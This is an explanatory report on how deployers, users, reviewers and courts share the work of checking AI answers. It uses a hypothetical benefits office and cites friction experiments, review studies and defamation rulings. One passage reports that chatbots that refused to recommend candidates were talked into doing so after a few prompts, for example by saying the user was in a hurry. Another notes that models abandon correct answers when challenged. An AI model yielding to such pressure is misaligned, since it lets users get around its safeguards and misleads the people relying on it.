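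One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, either by choosing from a list or by writing an answer. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People prompted to examine assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those prompted to consider "what if" accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people given no prompt. Doing both was not significantly better than any other option. The assumptions prompt may work better because it directs attention to what is unstated in the plan. One interviewee used it to notice that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the task materials.

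A regression in the same paper found the opposite, that feedback was less accurate after the assumptions prompt than after no prompt. But the regression ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and it makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, although people did worse on them. Both oddities would make sense if the researchers had accidentally modelled inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. Until they clear this up, the evidence that the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt is weak.

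The comparison may also understate the effect of a prompt, because even the group without one faced more friction than most chatbot users do. Everyone had to rate the draft twice and write feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback.

Participants' opinions were again a poor indicator of effectiveness. They rated the combined prompt as the most helpful, although it was no more effective than the assumptions prompt alone and felt more demanding. According to the paper's summary, users found the "what if" prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the survey ratings of those two did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the "what if" prompt.

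Asking about assumptions is promising for the bus-fare answer because the error is an unstated condition. The caseworker might see "This answer assumes that the client is: (a) working, (b) elderly or disabled, (c) living alone." If she knows that the client is 45 and healthy, the correct option, (b), would show her that the answer doesn't apply. But in the experiment a language model wrote the options, and a model that overlooked the age condition in its answer might also leave it out of the list. The office could have staff write the options for its most common questions.

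A partial explanation makes the user supply the missing reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. In both studies, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Perhaps full explanations made answers easy to check in these tasks, as they did in the mazes, and partial explanations helped less with checking. An office that already shows the relevant rule should therefore not leave out part of it to make people think.

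Answering first can go wrong when the answer is a piece of writing. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond et al., 2024), 34 people used a language model to help write customer support answers from company documents, on subjects such as employee benefits. Three friction designs improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm done by invented content. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A caseworker answering a yes-or-no question would have to choose between the two, but one writing a letter could tell a client both that his fares are deductible and that they aren't.

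*Who Does What?*, on the roles people give to language models, cites research suggesting that forcing can even make overreliance worse in some settings.

None of these experiments made people open a source before they could accept an answer. An office that requires this should log how long the source stays open, because a caseworker who closes it after two seconds hasn't read the rule.

### Right answers, lost users and worn-out prompts

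An office also needs to know whether friction makes people reject correct answers or stop using the tool, and whether the friction still works after a month.

There is little evidence on how added friction affects people when the AI's answer is right. The 2021 figures suggest a small loss. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people without a prompt were the most likely to reject an error-free draft and those who examined assumptions were the least likely, but the differences could be due to chance. Wrong answers were far more common in these experiments than in a benefits office, making up a quarter of the suggestions in one and three of the five drafts in the other. Neither experiment shows what happens when 95% of answers are right and nearly every interruption delays someone who was about to decide correctly.

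There is almost no evidence on whether added friction makes people quit, because researchers pay participants to finish. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to four groups in turn, which should have made the groups equal in size, but 60 people finished without a prompt and only 45 with the assumptions prompt. The researchers attribute the difference to dropouts. If the prompt drove people away, the 45 who stayed may have been more diligent than participants in the other groups, which would make the prompt look more effective than it is. But 59 people finished with both prompts, so the amount of friction doesn't explain the dropouts.

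A claimant who gives up on the office's assistant may ask a general chatbot that has never seen the manual. If one question in twenty went to a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the office's assistant, claimants would get 25 more wrong answers a month, and none of them would appear in the office's records.

A search found no experiments that followed people as they used AI answers with added friction for weeks. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing tasks about an hour. In the writing tasks, people given the assumptions prompt examined more steps than they had to, but they knew they were in a study and had only five tasks.

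Research on computer security gives a reason to expect the effect to fade. *AI Watchdog* (2026), on detecting manipulation in chatbot conversations, cites *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a 2018 study by Vance and colleagues that used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to examine how people get used to security warnings over time. A required step is harder to ignore than a warning, because the user must act before she can continue. But she can learn to do it without thinking, as many people do when they accept cookies on a website. The office would then lose time to the delay every month and get little in return.

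### What 20 seconds costs

Suppose the office adds a 20-second step to each of its 10,000 monthly answers, and the step cuts the number of wrong answers that users accept by a quarter, as in 2021. The step adds about 56 hours of delay a month, not counting any checking it leads to, and prevents about 99 of the 395 errors that previously got through. That is 34 minutes of delay per error prevented, which compares well with the 114 minutes of checking per error caught in the original example.

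Users rejecting correct answers is a bigger worry. If the apparent five-point loss in 2021 was real and applied here, users would reject 475 more correct answers a month to avoid accepting 99 wrong ones.

The office could add the step only to the riskiest tenth of answers, which would take under six hours. The benefit depends on how many of the wrong answers the risk score places in that tenth. The table compares a random tenth with tenths chosen by two risk scores, one only as good as the best result on law questions in the study by Sychev and colleagues (0.69) and one much better (0.90).

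| Answers with the extra step | Delay per month | Wrong answers among them | Errors prevented | Right answers lost, if the 2021 loss is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 hours | 500 | 99 | 475 |
| A random tenth | 5.6 hours | 50 | 10 | 48 |
| Riskiest tenth, weak score | 5.6 hours | 130 | 26 | 44 |
| Riskiest tenth, good score | 5.6 hours | 320 | 63 | 34 |

With the good score, the office gets nearly two thirds of the benefit with a tenth of the delay, and it prevents more errors than the number of right answers it loses. Even with the weak score, the time needed to prevent an error falls from 34 minutes to 13.

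Targeting can backfire if users assume that an answer shown without a delay is safe. With the weak score, 370 of the 500 wrong answers appear without the extra step. Users were catching about 78 of these. If they stop checking answers that have no extra step, the office loses those 78 catches and gains 26 from the targeted ones. With the good score, it would lose 38 and gain 63. The office should therefore keep measuring how often people check the answers that have no extra step.

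The office could also consider how serious an error would be when deciding which answers need the extra step. A doubtful answer about opening hours matters less than a probably correct one telling somebody that he doesn't qualify. The office could add the step to every answer that would stop a person from applying. This would require a reliable way to recognise such answers, but no risk score.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest also considering the user, and using the strongest designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a system from the same Harvard group that asks questions to gauge how much a person relies on the AI, then intervenes more if needed. Varying the friction from case to case might also make users slower to form a new habit, but a caseworker may resent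 having to wait longer than the colleague at the next desk.

### Who benefits from being slowed down

Friction delays everyone equally, but the people it helps most may be those who already think hard. Psychologists measure this tendency as need for cognition, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines as a stable willingness to take on mental work that isn't required. If people with a high need for cognition gain more, friction widens the gap between them and everyone else.

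Buçinca and colleagues tested for this by dividing their participants into two halves. The table covers only the questions the AI got wrong.

| | Explanations | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| **High need for cognition** | | |
| Followed the wrong choice of ingredient to remove | 77% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% |
| **Low need for cognition** | | |
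| Followed the wrong choice of ingredient to remove | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 3% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that friction helped the first group more. The difference is clearest on the full task, where the second group's gain was small and could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove. Friction also cut the rate of following wrong suggestions by about 26% in each group, though the second group's drop could also be due to chance.

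The objection is only partly right about this experiment. Friction helped people in both groups see what was wrong with the meal, but those who disliked effortful thinking seldom found the best replacement. At the benefits office, a claimant who has to stop may realise that the bus-fare answer looks too simple but still not know where to find the rule. The office can help by putting the passage and a phone number next to the prompt.

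The partial-explanation studies give the objection a little more support. In those studies, people high in need for cognition benefited more from the AI's explanations, though that finding is about explanations in general, not just partial ones.

The people who benefited most from friction in the 2021 experiment also disliked it most. Among those high in need for cognition, liking fell from 3.75 to 3.44 out of 5 and trust from 3.89 to 3.56, while the others rated friction about the same as explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might accept, and benefit from, stricter designs. They did not test this, and an office would have trouble justifying longer delays for claimants who score low on a personality questionnaire.

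The delay also varies between people. A caseworker may pick the right assumption in 20 seconds, while a claimant who reads Amharic might need several minutes to understand an English prompt. Writing the prompts once and translating them properly would reduce that difference.

People often reply that friction suits professionals who make high-stakes decisions, but that consumers shouldn't have to put up with it. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects doctors and judges to be more willing to accept such steps, while ordinary users typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. He offers no measurements, but the argument has some merit. An employer can require its staff to use a step, pay for the time and train them to use it well. A caseworker may also have too little reason of her own to check an answer, because her mistake can harm a client who never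 saw the answer.

But professionals also see the step most often. At 20 seconds per answer, a caseworker who reads 100 answers a day would spend 33 minutes on it, and after a few weeks she may click through it automatically. A claimant who asks two questions a year would spend 40 seconds on it and wouldn't see it often enough to get used to it. For caseworkers, the office should therefore limit the step to the few answers that would change what a client receives. If those are a tenth of the total, the step would take about three minutes a day.

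With claimants, the assistant could use the 20 seconds to ask for facts that only they know. If it asks "How old are you, and do you have a disability?" before answering a question about bus fares, it can apply the rule to the claimant's case, and she doesn't need to spot a missing condition.

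## Moving the check to the deployer or to other people

Even an assistant that asks for a claimant's age can get the rule wrong. The benefits office could take over some of the checking itself in four ways:

- write and check answers to common questions in advance;
- have the assistant refuse to answer when its answer is too likely to be wrong;
- have staff review answers before claimants see them;
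- check a sample of answers afterwards and send corrections.

### Checking a common answer once

Suppose 2,000 people ask what counts as income and all get the same answer. If 10% of them spend five minutes each checking it, that takes nearly 17 hours in total. A caseworker could check the answer once and add any missing conditions in half an hour, which would also protect the 1,800 people who don't check.

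Suppose the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that users who check find an error 70% of the time, while the caseworker finds it 90% of the time. Without her check, an average of 93 people are left with an error, but with it the average falls to 10, even if no user checks. That average reflects a one in 200 chance that she misses an error and all 2,000 people get it, so a second reader is worth another half hour for the most common questions.

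Users spend an average of half a minute each on checking (10% of five minutes), so the caseworker's half-hour check saves time overall only if more than 60 people get the answer. A question like "My son stays with his grandmother on weekdays and earned €300 last month, so do we still qualify?" may come up only once. The caseworker would then spend half an hour to save half a minute, and she might first have to ask for facts the claimant left out, though her check could still prevent a costly mistake.

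Checking once also works only if everyone gets the text the caseworker checked, so the office has to store the approved text and show it unchanged. It also has to match questions to answers correctly, or a student who asks about his grant could get an accurate answer about wages.

Suppose 20 common questions account for 4,000 of the 10,000 monthly answers, and approved text cuts the error rate on those answers from 5% to 0.5%. Total uncaught errors then fall from 395 to about 257 a month. The initial checks take ten hours, or about four minutes per error prevented in the first month. After that, staff only recheck answers when a rule changes. The benefit is smaller if the assistant already does better on common questions than on rare ones.

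Competing chatbot companies can share this work by relying on the same organisation's checks. Democracy Works, a non-partisan American non-profit, maintains a database of voting information. OpenAI uses it for questions about voting and registration, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Anthropic said in October that Claude would use it too, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026).

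### Refusing the riskiest questions

The assistant can refuse to answer when a risk score, such as one based on word probabilities, is above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more wrong answers but also more right ones. The table shows this tradeoff for 10,000 questions with a 5% error rate, using the weak and good risk scores from the friction example (0.69 and 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing).

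| Share of questions answered | Error rate among answers, weak score | Right answers withheld, weak score | Error rate among answers, good score | Right answers withheld, good score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 4.1% | 870 | 2.0% | 680 |
| 80% | 3.6% | 1,790 | 1.2% | 1,600 |
| 70% | 3.2% | 2,720 | 0.8% | 2,560 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4,630 | 0.4% | 4,520 |

The assistant can cut its error rate by more than half by refusing a tenth of questions if it uses the good score, but it has to refuse half of them if it uses the weak one. Further refusals also help less. With the good score, the assistant withholds about 320 wrong answers in its first 1,000 refusals and only about 80 in the next 1,000.

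The error rate among answered questions leaves out the people who got no answer. If caseworkers take over 1,000 refused questions a month at five minutes each, they need 83 hours. If nobody takes them over, claimants may ask a general chatbot instead. If all 1,000 questions go to a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, claimants will get 100 wrong answers. With the weak score, the refusals withheld only 130 wrong answers, so the net reduction is at most 30. It could easily be zero, because questions that are hard for the office's assistant are probably hard for other chatbots too.

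Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In Spanish, 32% of responses to voting questions were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The figures don't separate deliberate refusals from technical failures. A single risk threshold could have a similar effect at the benefits office. If answers in Amharic are riskier, the assistant will refuse more questions in Amharic, and the office's one Amharic speaker will have a longer queue.

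A model instructed to refuse certain questions may still answer them. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five refused at first. After two or three prompts, four of them gave lists of candidates to a supposed liberal voter and a supposed conservative one, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Saying that the user was in a hurry got around most of the refusals. The chatbots were refusing to stay neutral rather than to be accurate, but a claimant could just as easily reword her question until she got an answer. The office should therefore use separate software to score every reply and block the risky ones.

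### Whether staff reviewers catch errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment, in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, four of them with errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

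The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, unrecognised signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the text but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that somebody has checked the facts.

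Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. The experiment was small, and doctors might take more care with patients they know than with the fictitious ones in the experiment. But more than a fifth of the drafts had errors, and reviewers may miss an even larger share of errors when errors are rarer. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made if they had written the replies themselves.

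If the office's staff spent two minutes reviewing each of the 10,000 answers, they would need 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. At the doctors' detection rate, 333 of the 500 wrong answers would still reach claimants. If claimants then stopped checking because staff had approved the answers, the review would prevent only 62 of the original 395 uncaught errors, and each would take more than five hours of staff time. If staff instead caught 90% of the wrong answers, the review would prevent 345 of the 395, and each would take 58 minutes.

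Human review works much better for some documents. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor can compare such a note with what she remembers of the consultation. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, as they are in legal research. The office's reviewers should therefore start with the rule's conditions and look for each one in the answer, instead of reading the answer for anything that seems wrong.

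Research on patient messages gives little reason to expect that reviewing AI drafts saves much time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, few staff used the drafts, nearly all the drafts needed editing, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their burden had fallen. An office that only asks its staff whether the assistant helps could therefore overestimate how much it does.

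Some of the burden comes from drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also produced drafts for messages that got no reply, which were 80% of all messages. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU researchers found a saving of about 20 seconds per response. At that rate, a clinician who uses 19 of 100 drafts saves just over six minutes, but she loses nearly seven if she spends five seconds glancing at each of the other 81.

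Newer research hasn't settled the matter. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The AI drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Shryock reports that the drafts often create more editing work than they save, while Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) says only that they could add work in some cases. The more cautious wording seems better, because the researchers measured how closely the drafts matched what doctors would write, not how long doctors took to fix them.

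### Checking a sample afterwards

Suppose staff check 300 of the month's 10,000 answers after claimants have seen them. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours. About 15 of the 300 will be wrong, and staff will spot 13 or 14 of those, but another 485 wrong answers will be outside the sample.

Sampling is more useful for errors that recur. If the assistant gives the same wrong advice about medical travel 200 times a month, staff have a more than 99% chance of spotting it at least once. If it gives that advice only ten times a month, the chance is about 25%. Once staff spot the error, they can search the records for the other cases and correct the advice for everyone.

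The office can send a correction only to people it can reach. Most visitors to its website are anonymous, so it could invite them to leave an email address or phone number in case an answer turns out to be wrong. When a caseworker gives advice by phone, she would have to record which client she advised and which AI answer she used. Otherwise the correction would reach only her, not the client.

Corrections can also arrive too late. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, compared with about 0.51% during a single week earlier in the campaign (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, Anthropic, 2026). If many people ask on the last possible day, a correction a week later doesn't help them. The office should therefore check answers to test questions before a benefits deadline.

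### How settings change the errors users see

The same model can expose users to different risks depending on how they reach it. The chatbot test that Gardner describes used popular Google searches as questions. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

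NPR reported the results in November 2026. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of the research through an API, the interface that developers use to build a model into their own products. According to Bot Mutiny, the testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

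Both sides could be right. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that directs people with questions about voting to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works. The banner gives voters somewhere to check a deadline, though it doesn't correct a wrong one in the answer. A comparison of the answers alone wouldn't show that benefit. The testers' comparison was internal, though, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two sets of answers matched.

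Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier round of this dispute, over an election test that also used APIs. Meta and Google said the consumer versions of their chatbots would better reflect their work on voter information. Anthropic said its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve controls in the API later.

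A benefits office that builds its assistant through an API is in the same position as those testers. It can't assume the assistant comes with the banners and standing instructions of the developer's own app, so it may have to write its own. Web search helps only when it is on and the model uses it. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models with search on used it for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms and answered the rest without it. The office should test its assistant with the exact settings claimants will use, and again whenever someone changes them.

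### Work passed on to colleagues

When a caseworker sends a colleague an AI-written summary without checking it, the colleague has to check it or risk relying on an error. Researchers call poor AI-generated work of this kind "workslop". In a representative survey of 962 American full-time desk workers reported in *Workslop*, 52.7% said they had sent workslop to others and 38% said they had received it from colleagues.

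The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* describes an estimate that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, and more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures agree only if about 40% of the employees bear the cost, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to over $22 million a year. The estimate also relies on people's memories. It doesn't subtract the time colleagues used to spend on bad work written without AI, so it can't show how much AI has added to the burden.

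Recipients often don't know they should check for AI errors. In a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, though many reported gains in efficiency or innovation.

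Software companies keep better records of who checks what. In June 2025, a mid-sized company set out to use AI to double the number of code changes its engineers completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers until April 2026, by which time output per developer had roughly doubled. The total number of changes had tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half.

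| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer (relative to start) | 1 | 2 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. At the start, 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. If the figures share the same starting point, there are now 310 changes for every original 100, and 99 of them have no human review, about nine times as many as at the start.

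There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reversals, in which developers undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all changes. But developers were making 1.8 times as many changes, so the number of reversals per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss some defects and don't show whether code has become harder to maintain. The company's records show a heavier load and thinner human checking, but not that more errors got through. The automated reviews may have caught as much as people used to, or the damage may take longer to appear.

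Anyone can read open-source code and propose changes to it, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what to accept. If someone uses AI to write a plausible but false report of a security flaw in two minutes, a maintainer may need an hour to establish that the flaw doesn't exist. Maintainers can't ignore plausible reports, because some describe real flaws.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often people reviewed proposed code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of changes without traceable AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Fewer than 30% of changes by "fleet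 operators" (apparently people who run many AI agents at once) had a human review. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, about half of that group's changes had one, so their work already got less review than other people's.

These figures show that some AI-assisted code gets less human attention, but they don't measure how much time maintainers lose. A low review rate could even mean that maintainers spend less time on each contribution.

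### Returning the cost to the sender

Recipients can limit how much each person sends them, or make senders do more of the work. For example, a conference could let each author submit up to five papers, publish every submission with its authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. The five-paper limit would affect only the most prolific authors, and it would not help if twice as many people submitted one paper each.

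The video may also take too little time to deter many people. Suppose a paper used to take 200 hours and AI cuts that to 20. Adding three hours for the video brings the total to 23, while three reviewers still spend perhaps five hours each. The video could be more useful as a test of understanding, because an author who can't explain a proof has to learn it or fail in public. If so, the rules could improve the papers without reducing their number.

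The machine learning conference ICLR now limits submissions more strictly for newcomers. For 2027, people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field may submit one paper, while everyone else may submit up to 20. This should deter people who mass-produce papers under new names, but it also prevents a careful newcomer from submitting two good papers while allowing an established author to submit 15 weak ones.

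Inside an organisation, senders can shorten the recipient's check by attaching the source they compared an AI answer with. The benefits office could require caseworkers who pass on an AI answer to attach the relevant rule. If that takes a caseworker one minute and saves each recipient three, an email to 20 colleagues who all check the answer saves nearly an hour. When the office writes to a claimant, it is the sender, so it should state the rule it applied and the facts it relied on, and give the phone number of someone who can correct them.

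## How courts, contracts and regulation assign the duty to check

The benefits office's contract with the company whose model it uses probably makes the office responsible for checking the model's answers, but courts and regulators don't always leave that duty with the office.

### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), ChatGPT users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it, and they rely on it at their "sole risk". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a similar instruction to "carefully evaluate all output" before relying on it from Google's terms for NotebookLM, a research tool. OpenAI's terms also cover sharing, so a caseworker who forwards an unchecked answer breaks her agreement with OpenAI, but the colleague who receives it isn't a party to that agreement.

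The notice on ChatGPT's screen, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", is much less demanding than the terms, because users decide what is important, while the terms cover everything they use. Following the terms for all 10,000 of the office's monthly answers would take 667 hours at four minutes each. Hardly anyone will do that, as OpenAI presumably knows, so the clause matters mainly after something has gone wrong.

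The terms for individuals also ban using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as a decision on housing, credit or insurance. The ban applies even when the user has checked the answer. A caseworker who used her own ChatGPT account to decide whether a client qualifies would break this rule.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* put the same duty on users but promise them more in return.

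| | Consumers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate answers | The user | The user |
| What OpenAI promises | Reasonable skill and care | Nothing about accuracy (the service comes "as is") |
| What OpenAI may have to pay | Losses that were foreseeable or that its breach of the terms caused | At most $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is more |
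| Where disputes go | The user's local courts | Mostly arbitration |

The $100 limit does apply to Europeans who use the service for business. OpenAI's separate contract for business customers makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of output. If the office built its assistant on an OpenAI model under that contract, the office would have the duty to check. The claimant never signed the contract, so it can't take away any rights she has against the office or OpenAI.

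### A reader who didn't believe the answer

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because of its warnings to users. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main parts of the order. Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. The summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

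Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and lost on three grounds:

1. The answer had no defamatory meaning. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact without trying to verify it, and Riehl didn't believe it.
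2. OpenAI was not at fault. Walters offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken. As a public figure he also had to show "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to prevent such errors led the industry, and Walters didn't contest this.
3. Walters had no claim to damages. He admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he had never asked for a retraction, which he needed to do before seeking punitive damages.

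The warnings counted both because they affected how a reasonable reader would understand the answer and because they were part of the care OpenAI had taken. Walters had argued that releasing a model known to invent facts is negligent in itself. The court replied that this rule would make a developer liable for every wrong answer, however careful the developer had been.

The ruling offers little guidance on uncaught errors, because the only person known to have read the error in this case caught it. Goldman writes on his blog that the case is so weak that it offers limited lessons, but that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this kind have no future.

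### Answers that readers had no reason to doubt

A year later, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, rejected the idea that readers should do the checking. Two related publishing companies had found that Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to one of their names. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place and frequent changes of name. The overview had mixed up the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies, and the page cited first didn't mention the publishers.

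The publishers complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they resubmitted theirs through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

In court, Google argued that sensible users can see from the links where the information comes from, can compare it with the overview, and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check. They gave three reasons why this didn't help Google:

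- A speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German press law already applies this to headlines, because many people read nothing else.
- The overview made a complete statement and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it.
- If everyone had to treat overviews as unreliable and open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

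The court held that Google could do the checking itself, at least by comparing the overview with the pages it was based on, much as the benefits office might check an answer against its manual. The court didn't need to decide whether Google has to do this only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. With that limit, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false statements.

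The injunction forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The two courts faced different facts. In the Georgia case, one well-informed reader had seen several warnings and checked the answer. In the Munich case, the overview was visible to anyone who searched for the company, including customers deciding whether to buy from it.

The law also differed. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The publishers wanted an order for Google to stop, which German law grants without proof of fault. Google also had to prove that factual claims damaging the publishers' reputation were true, and it couldn't. The publishers lost on an allegation that they worked with a certain debt collector, because it wasn't damaging in itself and they hadn't proved it false. A company could therefore win a case like Walters's and lose one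 like the publishers' with the same model and the same precautions.

Google said in June that it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The company says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews present web content (The Decoder, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) points out that Google has also repeated the argument that failed in court, that "people can dig deeper and verify". Participants in Ouyang and Narechania's study, however, seldom clicked on references.

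### Whether the German courts disagree

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court found for Google. LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) concerned AI answers that listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The company behind the brands said Google was infringing its trademarks. The court disagreed, because a trademark claim requires Google to have used the names in its own commercial communication, and in the court's view Google only provided the technical means of presenting other websites' content.

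The Decoder describes this as the opposite conclusion, though in a different context. The difference in context matters more, because the perfume case turned on whether Google was advertising, not on whether anyone should have caught a false statement. *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, calls the rulings "not necessarily contradictory", partly because the Berlin answers stayed close to the linked pages while the Munich ones added claims of their own.

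The courts differ in how they see the product. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by another law firm, Grünecker, prefers the Berlin view. It argues that search engines have always processed information automatically, and that treating every generated answer as the company's own statement would encourage companies to block too much. It still advises companies to be ready to compare a disputed answer with its sources.

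A third court has since agreed with the Munich court. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order of 24 September 2026 from the regional court in Aachen. A doctor learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a chat format, attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google replied that it would do nothing, and a lawyer's letter didn't help. The court banned the statements less than four weeks after the doctor learned of them.

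The Aachen judges thought that Google could easily have checked the statements. They wrote that Google would have found them to be false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a poor general method because models sometimes abandon a correct answer when challenged, so a person with a real conviction could use it to have a true statement about that conviction removed. The doctor had better evidence, a sworn statement, and the judges themselves knew that the criminal case had involved someone else.

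Lower courts made all three decisions in urgent proceedings. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Germany's highest civil court may soon rule on the issue, because a court in Hamm allowed an appeal to it in a related unfair-competition case.

### An organisation's own chatbot

The benefits office is more like an airline than like Google, because it answers questions about its own rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it also linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such reductions after travel. He flew and then applied, and the airline refused.

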